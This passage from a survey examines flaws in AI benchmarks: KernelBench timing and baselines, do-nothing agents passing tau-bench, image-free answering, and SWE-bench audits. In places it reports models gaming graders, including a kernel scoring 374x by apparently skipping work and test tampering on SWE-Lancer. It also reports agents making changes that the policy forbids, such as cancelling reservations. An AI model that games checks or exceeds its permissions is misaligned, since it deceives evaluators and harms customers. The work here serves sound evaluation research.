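The BF16 averages cover only solved tasks, and GPT-5.5 solved 84.5% of level 2 tasks in BF16, compared with 99% in the main experiment, so the BF16 averages leave out more failures. The reference also ran without PyTorch's compiler, which fuses operations automatically. Zhang and colleagues expect that a compiled baseline would have lowered the models' scores on levels 2 and 3 in the main experiment. It would probably also reduce the 1.63x speedup.

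### Tasks too short to time well

The Scaling Intelligence Lab found that dozens of tasks in the first two levels of the original KernelBench finished within microseconds on an H100. Launching a GPU program takes a fixed amount of time, which can account for most of the measured time in such short tasks.

Launch overhead can make the measured speedup smaller or larger than the speedup in computation. Suppose each launch takes 5 microseconds. If a model cuts the computing time of a single operation from 4 microseconds to 2, the measured time falls from 9 to 7, so the speedup is 1.29x instead of 2x. Now suppose the reference runs five operations of 1 microsecond each and launches each one separately, for a total of 30 microseconds. A fused program that computes no faster but launches only once takes 10 microseconds, a speedup of 3x. Anyone who works with such small inputs does get that speedup,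 but it mostly disappears on large ones.

For v0.1, the lab resized the inputs so that each task in these levels takes between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an H100. One task that multiplies batches of matrices went from 0.104 milliseconds to 8.47, and one that adds up numbers went from 0.0148 to 5.41. The change keeps the tasks and removes most of the launch problem. It also changes what a speedup measures, so results on the original version and v0.1 aren't comparable, even for tasks with the same name.

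Better timing methods also help. Wiedemann and colleagues found that, for very fast programs, the command that waits for the GPU to finish adds a significant delay, so they run a program many times before each wait. In *JAXBench*, a benchmark for Google's TPU chips, Tschand, Hong and colleagues (2026) estimate that work outside the chip can make up 10–20% of the measured time for programs that take less than a millisecond. They avoid counting this work by reading the times from the chip's own activity log.

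Tschand and colleagues also adapted 33 tasks from KernelBench and enlarged each one until the compiled reference used at least 60% of the chip's peak capacity for matrix arithmetic. This guards against short tasks and also against slow baselines, because a program that does the same arithmetic can then be at most 1.67 times as fast as the reference.

### Checking times against the hardware limit

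The same reasoning gives a check that needs no test inputs at all. A GPU has a maximum rate of arithmetic and a maximum rate of moving data to and from memory, and together these set a minimum time for any calculation. Scaling Intelligence Lab works through an example, the multiplication of two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in BF16 on an H100:

- **Arithmetic:** The job takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion, because each step involves one multiplication and one addition. At 990 trillion operations per second, that takes about 0.138 milliseconds.
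- **Memory:** The GPU must read two matrices and write one, at 2 bytes per number. That is about 100 million bytes, which takes about 0.03 milliseconds at 3.35 trillion bytes per second.

The GPU can compute and move data at the same time, so the lower limit on runtime is the longer of the two times, 0.138 milliseconds. A shorter measured time means something is wrong. The program may have skipped the work, or the timer may have missed part of it. The lab also recommends looking more closely at programs that come very near the limit, since the estimate assumes perfect use of the hardware and no launch overhead.

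This check would have caught the ReLU program that scored 374x. On an H100, moving the data alone takes more than half as long as PyTorch takes for the whole task, so a valid program could be at most about 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues used an H200, which has faster memory, but that cannot explain such a large difference.

The limit is valid only if the task requires the work it assumes. Suppose one of the two matrices in the example is diagonal. A correct program can then scale the rows of the other matrix. It reads one full matrix and writes one, which takes about 0.02 milliseconds at peak memory speed, seven times faster than the supposed limit. A time below the limit is therefore a reason to inspect the program, but it does not prove that the model cheated.

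The check can also expose slow baselines. *SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Nvidia that derives hardware limits from a program's source code. A language model first translates the program into a simpler form, and the tool runs both versions to confirm that their outputs match. Fixed rules then count the arithmetic and the memory traffic. The translation step matters because a language model is unreliable when asked for the limit directly. In the paper's test of that direct approach, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right limit for 96 of the 100 level 1 tasks but only 19 of the 50 level 3 tasks.

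On some KernelBench tasks, PyTorch took orders of magnitude longer than the limit. A large gap alone does not make a baseline unfair, because the limit may be unachievable. At level 3, Huang and colleagues found up to 7.8 times more room for improvement when they assumed that a program could fuse operations across the whole network. To do so, the program would have to keep all intermediate results on the chip, which has limited memory.

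### Scoring against the limit or against experts

Some recent benchmarks build the hardware limit into the score. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, took 235 tasks from real AI models and scored each program by how much of the gap between a baseline and the limit it closes:

score = (B − L) / ((T − L) + (B − L))

Here B is the baseline time, L is the hardware limit and T is the time of the model's program. A program that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1.

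The baseline still affects the score. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a program that takes 75 scores 0.67. If a carelessly written baseline takes 400, the same program scores 0.93. But because no score can exceed 1, one bad task cannot dominate the average the way a 100x speedup can dominate an average of speedups. To keep the baselines fast, Lin and colleagues had AI agents optimize them over several rounds. They keep these baselines private and may replace them with faster ones, which would make old scores no longer comparable with new ones.

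Lin and colleagues also provide evidence that ordinary baselines vary widely in how slow they are. They compared each program's speedup over PyTorch with its remaining distance from the limit, measured as T divided by L. The correlation was only 0.10 on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying the two quantities gives the PyTorch reference's own distance from the limit. If every reference were equally slow, a higher speedup would always mean a smaller remaining distance, and the correlation would be −1. The near-zero correlation therefore means that some references are much slower than others, so a high speedup may be mostly due to a slow reference.

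Another solution is to compare models with the best existing programs. In *ForgeKernel*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) timed their system against expert-written libraries and programs from other AI systems, all re-run on their own machines. Across 29 test configurations, the system was on average 1.10 times as fast as the reference, and it matched or beat the reference in 25. This is better evidence of skill than a much larger speedup over plain PyTorch. The result does not conflict with the 0.88x of Zhang and colleagues, since ForgeKernel uses newer models and revises its programs many times.

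### Whether a slow baseline makes a comparison unfair

Researchers disagree about what to do with slow baselines. Lange and colleagues remove the tasks, while Zhang and colleagues change the baseline. Wiedemann and colleagues argue that such tasks can stay because "the comparison is still fair", although they used the filtered set to match earlier work. Removing tasks would not have solved the TF32 problem, which comes from how the reference runs rather than from the task.

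The fairness claim is correct for one kind of comparison. Suppose two methods each write correct programs for the same n tasks. The baseline times are b₁ to bₙ, the first method's times are x₁ to xₙ and the second method's are y₁ to yₙ. The ratio of their geometric mean speedups is

[(b₁/x₁) × … × (bₙ/xₙ)]^(1/n) / [(b₁/y₁) × … × (bₙ/yₙ)]^(1/n) = [(y₁/x₁) × … × (yₙ/xₙ)]^(1/n)

Every b cancels, so a slow baseline cannot change which method wins or by what factor. This is not true of other summaries. Suppose method A takes 4 milliseconds on one task and 10 on a second, while method B takes 10 and 5. A sound baseline takes 8 milliseconds on each task, but a carelessly written one takes 80 on the second.

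| Summary | Sound baseline: A | Sound baseline: B | Careless baseline: A | Careless baseline: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 1.26x | 1.13x | 4.00x | 3.58x |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.40x | 1.20x | 5.00x | 8.40x |
| fast_1 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Geometric mean, minimum 1x per task | 1.41x | 1.26x | 4.00x | 4.00x |

A is 1.12 times as fast as B by geometric mean with either baseline. The careless baseline reverses the ranking by arithmetic mean, breaks the tie in fast_1, and creates a tie when every speedup below 1x counts as 1x. METR and Tschand and colleagues both use such a minimum, the latter because a correct but slow program would otherwise score worse than an incorrect one. With this minimum, the baseline no longer cancels when methods are compared. In every row, the careless baseline makes at least one method look much better than it is.

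The size of the advantage that Wiedemann and colleagues report for their system depends on which average is used. On 12 tasks, their system and an earlier one from Lange and colleagues both produced correct programs every time. The arithmetic mean speedups were 12.1x and 8.9x, which gives the reported 36% advantage. The geometric means were 5.2x and 3.5x, an advantage of 49%. Only the 49% figure is independent of the baselines, some of which were slow. For operations that compute gradients, the reference time included the overhead of PyTorch's automatic differentiation, but the generated program's time did not. The 12.1x is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much time the programs would save a user.

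For the baselines to cancel, both methods must also solve the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues average only over the tasks that a model solved, so when two models solve different tasks, some baselines do not cancel. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Kevin*, a model trained to write GPU code, by counting a failure as a speedup of 0x. A single zero would make a geometric mean zero, so they use the arithmetic mean, in which the baselines do not cancel.

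Kevin's mean speedup over the baseline was 1.10x, compared with 0.85x for a version trained without repeated revision. But both solved 82% of the tasks and beat the baseline on 43%. Kevin exceeded 1.5x on 20% of tasks, compared with 16% for the other version. A few tasks with very slow baselines could still account for much of the difference in the means.

Finally, both methods must run on the same hardware with the same settings. PyTorch's speed varies from one GPU to another, so two studies can use the same reference program and still have different baselines. When Wiedemann and colleagues re-timed Lange and colleagues' 12 programs on an older GPU with their own timing method, the arithmetic mean speedup fell from 15.6x to 8.9x, while the geometric mean rose from 2.6x to 3.5x.

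## Evidence from solvers that should fail

Checking outputs and running times works for GPU code, but most benchmarks have no random inputs to vary and no baseline to time. A more general test is to run a solver that lacks the ability being measured and inspect every task it passes, since skill cannot explain those passes. Such a trivial solver might do nothing, guess at random, or answer questions about an image it never receives.

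The opposite check is to run the reference solution, which must pass. Either check alone can miss a useless grader, because a grader that accepts everything will accept the reference solution and one that rejects everything will reject the trivial solver.

SWE-bench includes both checks, since every task has a test that fails before the developer's fix and passes after it. *BenchMeUp* (2026), a system that builds software benchmarks from written specifications, adds a third step for bug-fixing tasks: the tests must fail again when the system removes the fix. This confirms that the fix, and not some other difference between the two versions, makes the tests pass.

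*ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark from Meta, applies the checks to individual tests. An agent receives a compiled program that it can run but not read, and must write new source code that behaves the same way. The developers discard any test that the original program does not pass reliably, and any test that a dummy program passes. A task with a weak test loses that test but stays in the suite.

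A dummy program is easy to reject, however, so a test that rejects it can still be poor. After an audit of the original tasks, Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 similar tasks, kept the rule and added controls for duplicated tests, exploitable graders and unfair requirements.

A passing reference solution is also limited evidence, because it shows only that the grader accepts one correct answer. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents handle emotional customers, replays its reference solutions automatically. Human reviewers also checked all 580 tasks and found 101 that needed correction. The pylint task described earlier would pass an automatic replay, because the developer's patch contains the function name that the hidden tests require.

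### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes both kinds of check in its Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers benchmarks where a model acts as an agent, taking a series of steps with tools. The checklist has two main conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being measured. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded.

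If a trivial solver passes a task, either the task has a shortcut or the grader accepts a wrong outcome. If the reference solution fails, either the task is impossible as set up or the grader rejects a right outcome. Neither check shows whether the flaw is in the task or the grader, so someone still has to read the task.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. These counts sound worse than they are, because one unmet item is enough for a violation. By the paper's own tables, MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, counts as violating task validity only because its prompt does not give software versions. The measured effects on scores are more informative:

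| Benchmark | Problem | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | agents can tamper with the tests | 100% without solving any task |
| tau-bench, airline section (customer service) | doing nothing often passes | 38% for an agent that does nothing |
| KernelBench (GPU code) | test inputs vary too little | correctness about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome section (computer use) | websites changed after release | a leading agent's score 28 points too low |
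| WebArena (website use) | loose answer matching and a lenient judge | scores 1.4–5.2% too high |

Regular runs of a reference solution would have caught the OSWorld problem, which broke 13 of 46 tasks. Four of the ten benchmarks, including OSWorld, have no automatic reference solver. GAIA is the only one of the ten with a reported result for anything like a trivial solver.

### What the do-nothing agent passed

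In tau-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer under a written company policy, using tools that read and change a database. The grader compares the final database with the correct one and, in some tasks, looks for required text in the agent's replies. When the policy forbids what the customer wants, the correct database is the one the agent started with.

An agent that returns nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50), compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. It also passed 6% of the retail tasks (about 7 of 115). A second trivial agent, which outputs all the data, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

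The do-nothing agent looks even better on tau-bench's measure of consistency, which is the share of tasks that an agent passes on all k attempts. That share falls as k grows for any agent whose results vary between attempts, but it stays at 38% for the do-nothing agent.

Zhu and colleagues introduce this flaw as a failure of task validity, but in their detailed assessment they give tau-bench full marks for task validity and list the flaw under outcome validity. The detailed assessment seems right, because the task is sound but the grader checks only part of the correct response. A customer who asks for a forbidden refund should get an answer, which a silent agent does not give.

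### Whether the benchmarks have been corrected

The corrections to tau-bench have mostly left this gap open. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) reports that airline tasks in tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, still use only the database check and the required-text check after the March 2026 release. An agent that does nothing passes both checks whenever a task requires no database change and no text. For 112 of the 114 retail tasks, the release added a language model that judges statements about the agent's conduct, but only 40 of those tasks have any statements to judge.

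According to Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, the same revision changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks. In two of them, the old answer key required the agent to issue a travel certificate. The new key does not, so leaving the database unchanged is now correct. Correcting an answer key can evidently create new trivial passes. The new keys may well still be better, since the policy can be read as allowing a certificate only after the customer changes or cancels a booking, and these customers want to do neither.

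Other groups have also concentrated on wrong answers. *SABER* (2025) reports annotation errors and underspecified tasks in tau-bench and offers a corrected version, tau-bench Verified. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned airline section describes a subset of 26 tasks. Its reasons for excluding the others include incorrect keys, keys that contradict the policy, and ambiguous requests, but it does not mention tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. Princeton HAL still publishes the full 50 tasks beside the subset and warns that 24 have known issues.

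KernelBench's developers repaired some tasks for v0.1. Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to correct an eleventh benchmark, CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on websites. The correction removed an overestimate of 33 points. The figures for the remaining benchmarks come from the versions tested in 2025, so anyone using a newer release should run the trivial solvers again.

### When doing nothing is the right answer

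Some passes by trivial solvers do show that a grader is worthless. In ComtradeBench, an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined this earlier benchmark of their own in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. An empty submission scored 0.648 out of 1, and invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones. A script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, while Kimi and Claude each scored 97.5.

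This happened because the grader checked only the form of the submission, not its contents, and because the software around the model did all the difficult work, such as retrying failed requests. Deleting tasks would not have helped, because every task had both faults. When the team made the models do this work themselves and compared their records with the true ones, eight models that had scored almost the same now scored between 0 and 0.974.

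The tau-bench tasks that an idle agent passes are different. They are not free points, because real agents often fail them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Princeton HAL's paper, reports 14 runs on the 50 airline tasks, and most scored below the idle agent's 38% (19 tasks). DeepSeek R1 scored 10% (5 tasks), so it must have failed at least 14 of the 19 tasks that the idle agent passes.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, on tau2-bench and recorded whether each agent changed the database and whether the task called for a change. Without added safeguards, the agents made a change when none was called for in 19.3% of airline attempts, for example by cancelling a reservation that the policy did not allow them to cancel. If tasks that call for no change are still about 38% of the airline section, the agents wrongly made a change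 in roughly half of their attempts at those tasks. These tasks measure whether an agent holds back when it should, which is part of its job.

When a do-nothing agent passes a task whose answer key requires a refusal, someone must still check that refusing is correct. Cao found seven airline tasks in which the policy supports more than one reading. One clause forbids changing flights on a basic economy ticket, while another lets the customer upgrade the cabin. The policy does not settle whether an agent may upgrade the ticket first and then change the flights. The answer key allowed this in one task and required a refusal in another. If a do-nothing agent passes the second task, that shows only that its inaction matched the annotator's reading of the policy.

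### Removing, pairing or reporting

Suppose a cautious model and a bold model both score 50% on the airline tasks. The model results below are hypothetical:

| Solver | 19 tasks that inaction passes | Other 31 tasks | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 100% | 0% | 38% |
| Cautious model | 79% | 32% | 50% |
| Bold model | 26% | 65% | 50% |

A rule that excludes any task that a dummy solver passes would remove the 19 tasks. The bold model would then lead by 65% to 32%, and the results would no longer show that it usually makes changes it should not. The rule suits ProgramBench, where the agent has to build something, but it is wrong for a benchmark in which refusing is sometimes correct.

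Pairing keeps these tasks in the benchmark without rewarding agents that always refuse. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) describes 96 retail tasks that an agent should decline, each paired with one that it can complete. The version to decline might lack an ordinary prerequisite or demand two incompatible results, and its counterpart is the original request. If an agent must pass both halves to earn a point, one that always refuses scores zero, and so does one that always complies. Pairing requires extra writing and makes the score stricter. A model that passes each half 80% of the time would pass only 64% of the pairs if its results on the two halves were independent.

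Reporting the trivial solver's score beside the models' scores takes the least work and keeps old scores comparable. The trivial solver's score is most useful when split as in the table, because the overall figure of 38% does not distinguish the cautious model from the bold one. Subtracting 38 points from every model's score would be a mistake, and would put DeepSeek R1 at minus 28%, because models do not automatically pass the tasks that the trivial solver passes.

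For an existing suite, it is therefore best to keep sound refusal tasks and report their results separately from those of the other tasks. For a new suite, pairing is worth the effort. Removing a task makes sense when it requires work, its grader gives credit for doing none, and nobody can repair the grader.

One possible repair is to have a language model check that the agent explained its refusal, but the database check should stay. In Im's study, the main language-model judge passed all 11 forbidden changes that human reviewers confirmed. Im also compared the graders with a rule that labels every conversation compliant with the policy. The rule agreed with the human labels 69% of the time, while the four automatic graders agreed 60–67% of the time, so these results don't show that the graders measure compliance.

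### Questions that half the input answers

For question-answering benchmarks, the usual trivial solver is a model that receives only part of the question. An early example comes from natural language inference, in which a system decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reported that a simple classifier trained on the second sentence alone labeled a large share of the test questions correctly. *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (2023) reports accuracy on SNLI, a well-known dataset, of 69% with the second sentence alone and 88% with both. Random guessing among the three labels would give about 33%.

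The shortcut came from how people wrote the sentences. In one example, the first sentence describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the "neither" sentence adds that she does so to provide for her family. Adding a motive is an easy way to write something plausible but unstated. If many writers do it, a classifier given only the second sentence can learn to predict "neither" when that sentence states a motive.

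*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran this kind of test on ten datasets and recommended it for all future ones. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar shortcuts when language models, rather than people, wrote the sentences.

Image questions have the same weakness. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the questions from six benchmarks without the images or videos, and the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions that the paper describes as having four options each, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.0% with images and 49.6% without, so it kept 73%. Part of that is luck, since random guessing would score 25%, which is 37% of the model's score with images.

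A blind model can do better than chance for several reasons. The wording may reveal the answer, as in a question from *ASTERISM* (2026) where the names of two castle towers suggest stone. General knowledge may be enough, as in a question about the color of a sidewalk, which is usually gray (*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, 2026). The questions may also have leaked into the model's training data. *ASTERISM* tests questions about several images by showing only one of them. It removed a question with two photographs of Singapore because either landmark is enough to identify the city.

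The result also depends on the prompt and on whether the solver was trained on the benchmark. GPT-5.1 did worse on most kinds of question when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess, so a missing-input test should use the benchmark's ordinary prompt. The team also trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A question that one model fails without the image may therefore still have a shortcut that another model can find. This may be true even of questions in MMMU-Pro, whose developers had already filtered out those that text-only models could solve.

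### Why one correct guess proves little

To clean a benchmark, Asadi and colleagues delete every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the image. On multiple-choice questions this deletes many sound ones. If k models guess independently among m options, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − 1/m)^k

With three models, that is 58% for four options and 49% for five. The rule would delete about half of a perfect benchmark.

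| Benchmark | Options | Questions deleted | Expected from guessing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 4 | 75% | 58% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 5 | 74% | 49% |
| MicroVQA | 5 | 77% | 49% |

A rough calculation suggests that more than half of the deleted questions were sound and were deleted only because a model guessed correctly. It assumes that all three models can answer the same third of MMMU-Pro's questions without the image and guess on the rest. Each model would then score 50% without the image, close to the actual 45–50%. The rule would delete the answerable third, plus 58% of the remainder because of lucky guesses. That is 72% in total, close to the actual 75%. If ten models guessed on every question, the rule would delete 94% of a flawless four-option benchmark.

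The deletions can also bias the scores. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 60% of a sound benchmark's questions from the images, and on the rest it picks the option it would have guessed blind. With four options per question, it scores 60% + 40% × 25% = 70%. Deleting every question it got right blind leaves only questions where its blind guess is wrong, so its score drops to 60%. An equally good model that has different blind guesses and wasn't used to choose the deletions would still score 70%.

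Something like this may have happened on MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images. After cleaning, GPT-5.1 answered 37 of 240 questions correctly (15.4%) with the images, fewer than the 48 or so expected from random guessing. Asadi and colleagues warn against comparing scores on the cleaned benchmark with those of models that weren't used in the cleaning.

Repeated trials are a better basis for deletion. If the tester shuffles the four options each time, a random guesser has a (1/4)^5, or about 0.1%, chance of getting all five trials right. That would wrongly flag about 2 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions. Repeated success by one model can still reflect a fixed preference that happens to be right, so it helps to test models from several developers and to look for a clue in the question that gives away the answer. When nobody can find one, it is safer to keep the question and publish the blind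 score next to the normal one.

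## Evidence from review by experts and AI auditors

Trivial solvers and reference solutions cannot reveal a grader that accepts the reference solution but rejects other correct ones. When another attempt fails, the attempt may be wrong, or it may be right and the test unfair, as Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. A reviewer has to read the task and decide what a fair grader would accept to tell which.

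### Three reviews of one benchmark family

OpenAI has reviewed SWE-bench and its descendants three times:

| Review | Tasks reviewed | How OpenAI chose them | Reviewers per task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024, SWE-bench | 1,699 | at random | 3 developers | 68.3% filtered out, 500 kept as SWE-bench Verified |
| February 2026, SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs | at least 6 engineers | 59.4% materially flawed |
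| July 2026, SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 | an automated filter flagged them | AI agents and a researcher; separately, 5 engineers | 200 broken per the agent-assisted review, 249 per the engineers |

OpenAI recruited 93 developers who knew Python for the first review, described in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Each had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labeled carefully. The developers then rated every task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 meant that the task should be removed. The developers could also report any other major problem.

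OpenAI used the worst of the three developers' ratings, so a single developer could remove a task. By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had an underspecified issue and 61.1% had unfair tests. About 540 tasks had no serious problem. From these, OpenAI kept as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour, and chose the rest at random.

OpenAI acknowledges that this rule discards many sound tasks. It can also let flawed ones through. Suppose 60% of tasks are flawed, each reviewer notices a flaw 60% of the time, and each wrongly flags a sound task 10% of the time. All three reviewers would then miss 6.4% of the flawed tasks (0.4³) and clear 72.9% of the sound ones (0.9³). The review would remove 67% of all tasks, close to the real figure, but about 12% of the remaining tasks would be flawed. That share would be higher if some flaws were hard for every reviewer to see.

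In the February 2026 audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks, and another team checked every problem they reported. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had material flaws, though all 82 had passed three reviewers in 2024. That rate applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. The 82 tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark, but the share of flawed tasks could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362.

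SWE-bench Pro went through two parallel reviews in July 2026, after the filter had compared the prompts, the tests and models' attempts. In one review, AI agents examined each task several times by reading the surrounding code, running the tests and studying how models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers judged each task. The two reviews found flaws in 27% and 34% of the suite, which OpenAI summarizes as about 30%. Any flaws among the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag would add to this.

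### Four types of fault

OpenAI sorts most of the faults into four types:

| Fault | What is wrong | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | they enforce details that the prompt leaves open | correct work fails |
| Underspecified prompt | it omits a requirement that the tests check and that nobody could reasonably infer | correct work fails |
| Misleading prompt | it points to behavior that the tests contradict | correct work fails |
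| Low-coverage tests | they check too little of the requested feature | incomplete work passes |

Aggarwal and Hu give an example of an overly strict test from the web framework Django. The issue describes a date-selection widget that crashes when someone submits a very large year, month or day, but it does not specify what the widget should return instead. A developer could reasonably return the submitted values, as the widget already does with other invalid dates. This stops the crash but fails the hidden test, which accepts only the string "0-0-0". The pylint task described earlier has a more extreme form of the same fault, since its tests cannot start without a function name that the task does not mention.

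Underspecified prompts often arise when a developer fixes several problems at once. In one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the developer's pull request resolved three issues with the same function, but the prompt contains only one of them. The tests check all three, and OpenAI found that models often fixed the issue in the prompt and then failed the tests for the other two. In the February audit, 49 of the 138 tasks had overly strict tests, 26 had tests for features the prompt didn't mention, and 7 had other flaws.

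A misleading prompt is worse, because a model that follows it will fail. One SWE-bench Pro prompt specifies the exact output, including the spacing, and gives examples that begin with one space, but the hidden tests require two.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of SWE-Bench Pro, describes a task whose tests have low coverage. The task asks for a cache, but the tests check only how the cache handles errors, so a cache that never stores or retrieves anything would pass.

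An overly strict test is hard to distinguish from an underspecified prompt, because either loosening the test or adding the missing detail to the prompt would fix the mismatch. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present BenchGuard, an AI auditor that has to choose between faults in the instructions and faults in the reference solution. They tell it to choose the instructions whenever both labels fit. Such conventions make the count for each type of fault less reliable than the total. In OpenAI's July audit, the engineers' categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases.

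### Why estimates for the same benchmark differ

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) estimates a much lower share of invalid tasks than OpenAI did. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading submissions had solved, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If the same rate holds for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. If it also holds for tasks that only one or two submissions had solved, the share rises to 10%.

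| Reviewers | Tasks examined | Judged faulty | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, June 2025 | 40 that five leading submissions failed | 14 | 5–10% (estimate) |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 82 | at least 16% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026 | all 500, for overly strict tests only | 117 | 23% |

Brand and Denain tried to be strict. For example, they counted a task as invalid because its issue mentioned negative hours while its tests also covered negative minutes. Even so, OpenAI's minimum estimate is higher than their upper one. The choice of tasks does not seem to explain the difference, because Brand and Denain's tasks, which five systems all failed, should include more flawed ones than OpenAI's, which one model failed some of the time. OpenAI's larger group of reviewers probably noticed more faults or applied a stricter standard.

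The flaw rate an audit finds also depends on which tasks it examines. Aggarwal and Hu used two AI models as judges and flagged 85% of the Verified tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved, but 5% of those that at least 90% of those submissions solved. An audit of tasks that models fail will therefore find a high rate of flaws. That rate will rise as models improve, because they will solve more of the tasks that are merely hard, and broken tasks will make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

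Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%) in SWE-bench Pro. This share is more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two teams counted different things. In 247 of the 480 tasks, the fault was in the grading setup or the environment. For instance, some graders ran the whole project's tests and could run out of memory. Another 21 tasks had no clear defect. The remaining 212, or 29% of the suite, had faults in their instructions or tests.

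The match with OpenAI's 30% is only limited evidence that the two teams agree. In 22 of the 212 tasks, the fault was that the instructions gave away part of the solution or the tests, which is not one of OpenAI's four types. Two teams can also reach similar totals by flagging different tasks.

### What reviewers saw and where they disagreed

Reviewers can believe an argument that a task is broken even when the argument is wrong, so the order in which they see the evidence matters. In the July audit, the engineers judged each task from the prompt, the tests and the reference solution before they read the automated analysis or a model's attempt. Their verdicts are therefore reasonably independent of the AI's opinion. But they reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, so the audit gives no estimate of how often they would call a sound task broken.

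Seeing the reference solution could also bias a reviewer by making one approach look like the natural one. Tu and colleagues think a similar effect causes many of the faults, since a benchmark's developers overlook choices they made themselves. Aggarwal and Hu tested the effect on their AI judges. Adding the reference solution changed 5 of 138 verdicts, while rerunning the same prompt changed 6. The reference solution therefore made no measurable difference, although people may react differently.

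The engineers judged 49 more tasks broken than the agent-assisted review did. Low-coverage tests may account for much of the difference. For 9.4% of the suite (about 69 tasks), the engineers' most common label was low-coverage tests, compared with 4.1% (about 30 tasks) in the agents' results. The automated pipeline relied partly on records of failed attempts, which may not reveal tests that check too little, because those tests let incorrect solutions pass. The agents could also look up a project's conventions in the surrounding code, which may have settled some points that seemed ambiguous from the prompt alone.

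OpenAI states that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task, which is hard to reconcile with the 37 of 286 flagged tasks that they did not count as broken. Either they found faults in those 37 that were too minor to count, or OpenAI was referring only to the 200 tasks that the agent-assisted review had judged broken.

### Broken tasks that models still solve

Models can pass some tasks that reviewers call broken. By July 2026, the best model passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, or 587 of its 731 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes. To pass a test that is too strict, the model has to guess an unstated requirement, infer it from the surrounding code or remember it from training.

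OpenAI suspected training leakage because GPT-5.2 solved the 31 near-impossible tasks mentioned earlier. Such passes are weak evidence of leakage on their own, because reviewers can overestimate how arbitrary a detail is. Aggarwal and Hu's judges wrongly flagged four tasks that nearly every leading submission passed. The details included an exact error message and the order of a list, and models apparently tend to make the same choices as the developers.

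OpenAI therefore looked for more direct evidence by using GPT-5 to test what GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized about each Verified task. GPT-5 received the task's description, reference solution and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out memorized details from each model. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not leaked those details in its prompts.

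Each of the three models reproduced the reference solution or exact wording from the issue for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only one task's ID, produced text from the issue, the developer's new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. The models had clearly seen some of the tasks in training, but this does not establish how many of their passes depended on it. OpenAI ran the same search on SWE-bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases.

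### Re-checking question sets

Question-and-answer benchmarks have simpler graders but often many more tasks. The widely used MMLU has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) argues that developers rarely revise benchmarks of this size after release because checking every question by hand is too expensive. A question can have ambiguous wording, a wrong answer key or a grader that misjudges responses. Grading errors take the most work to find, because a reviewer has to read the models' responses as well as the question and key.

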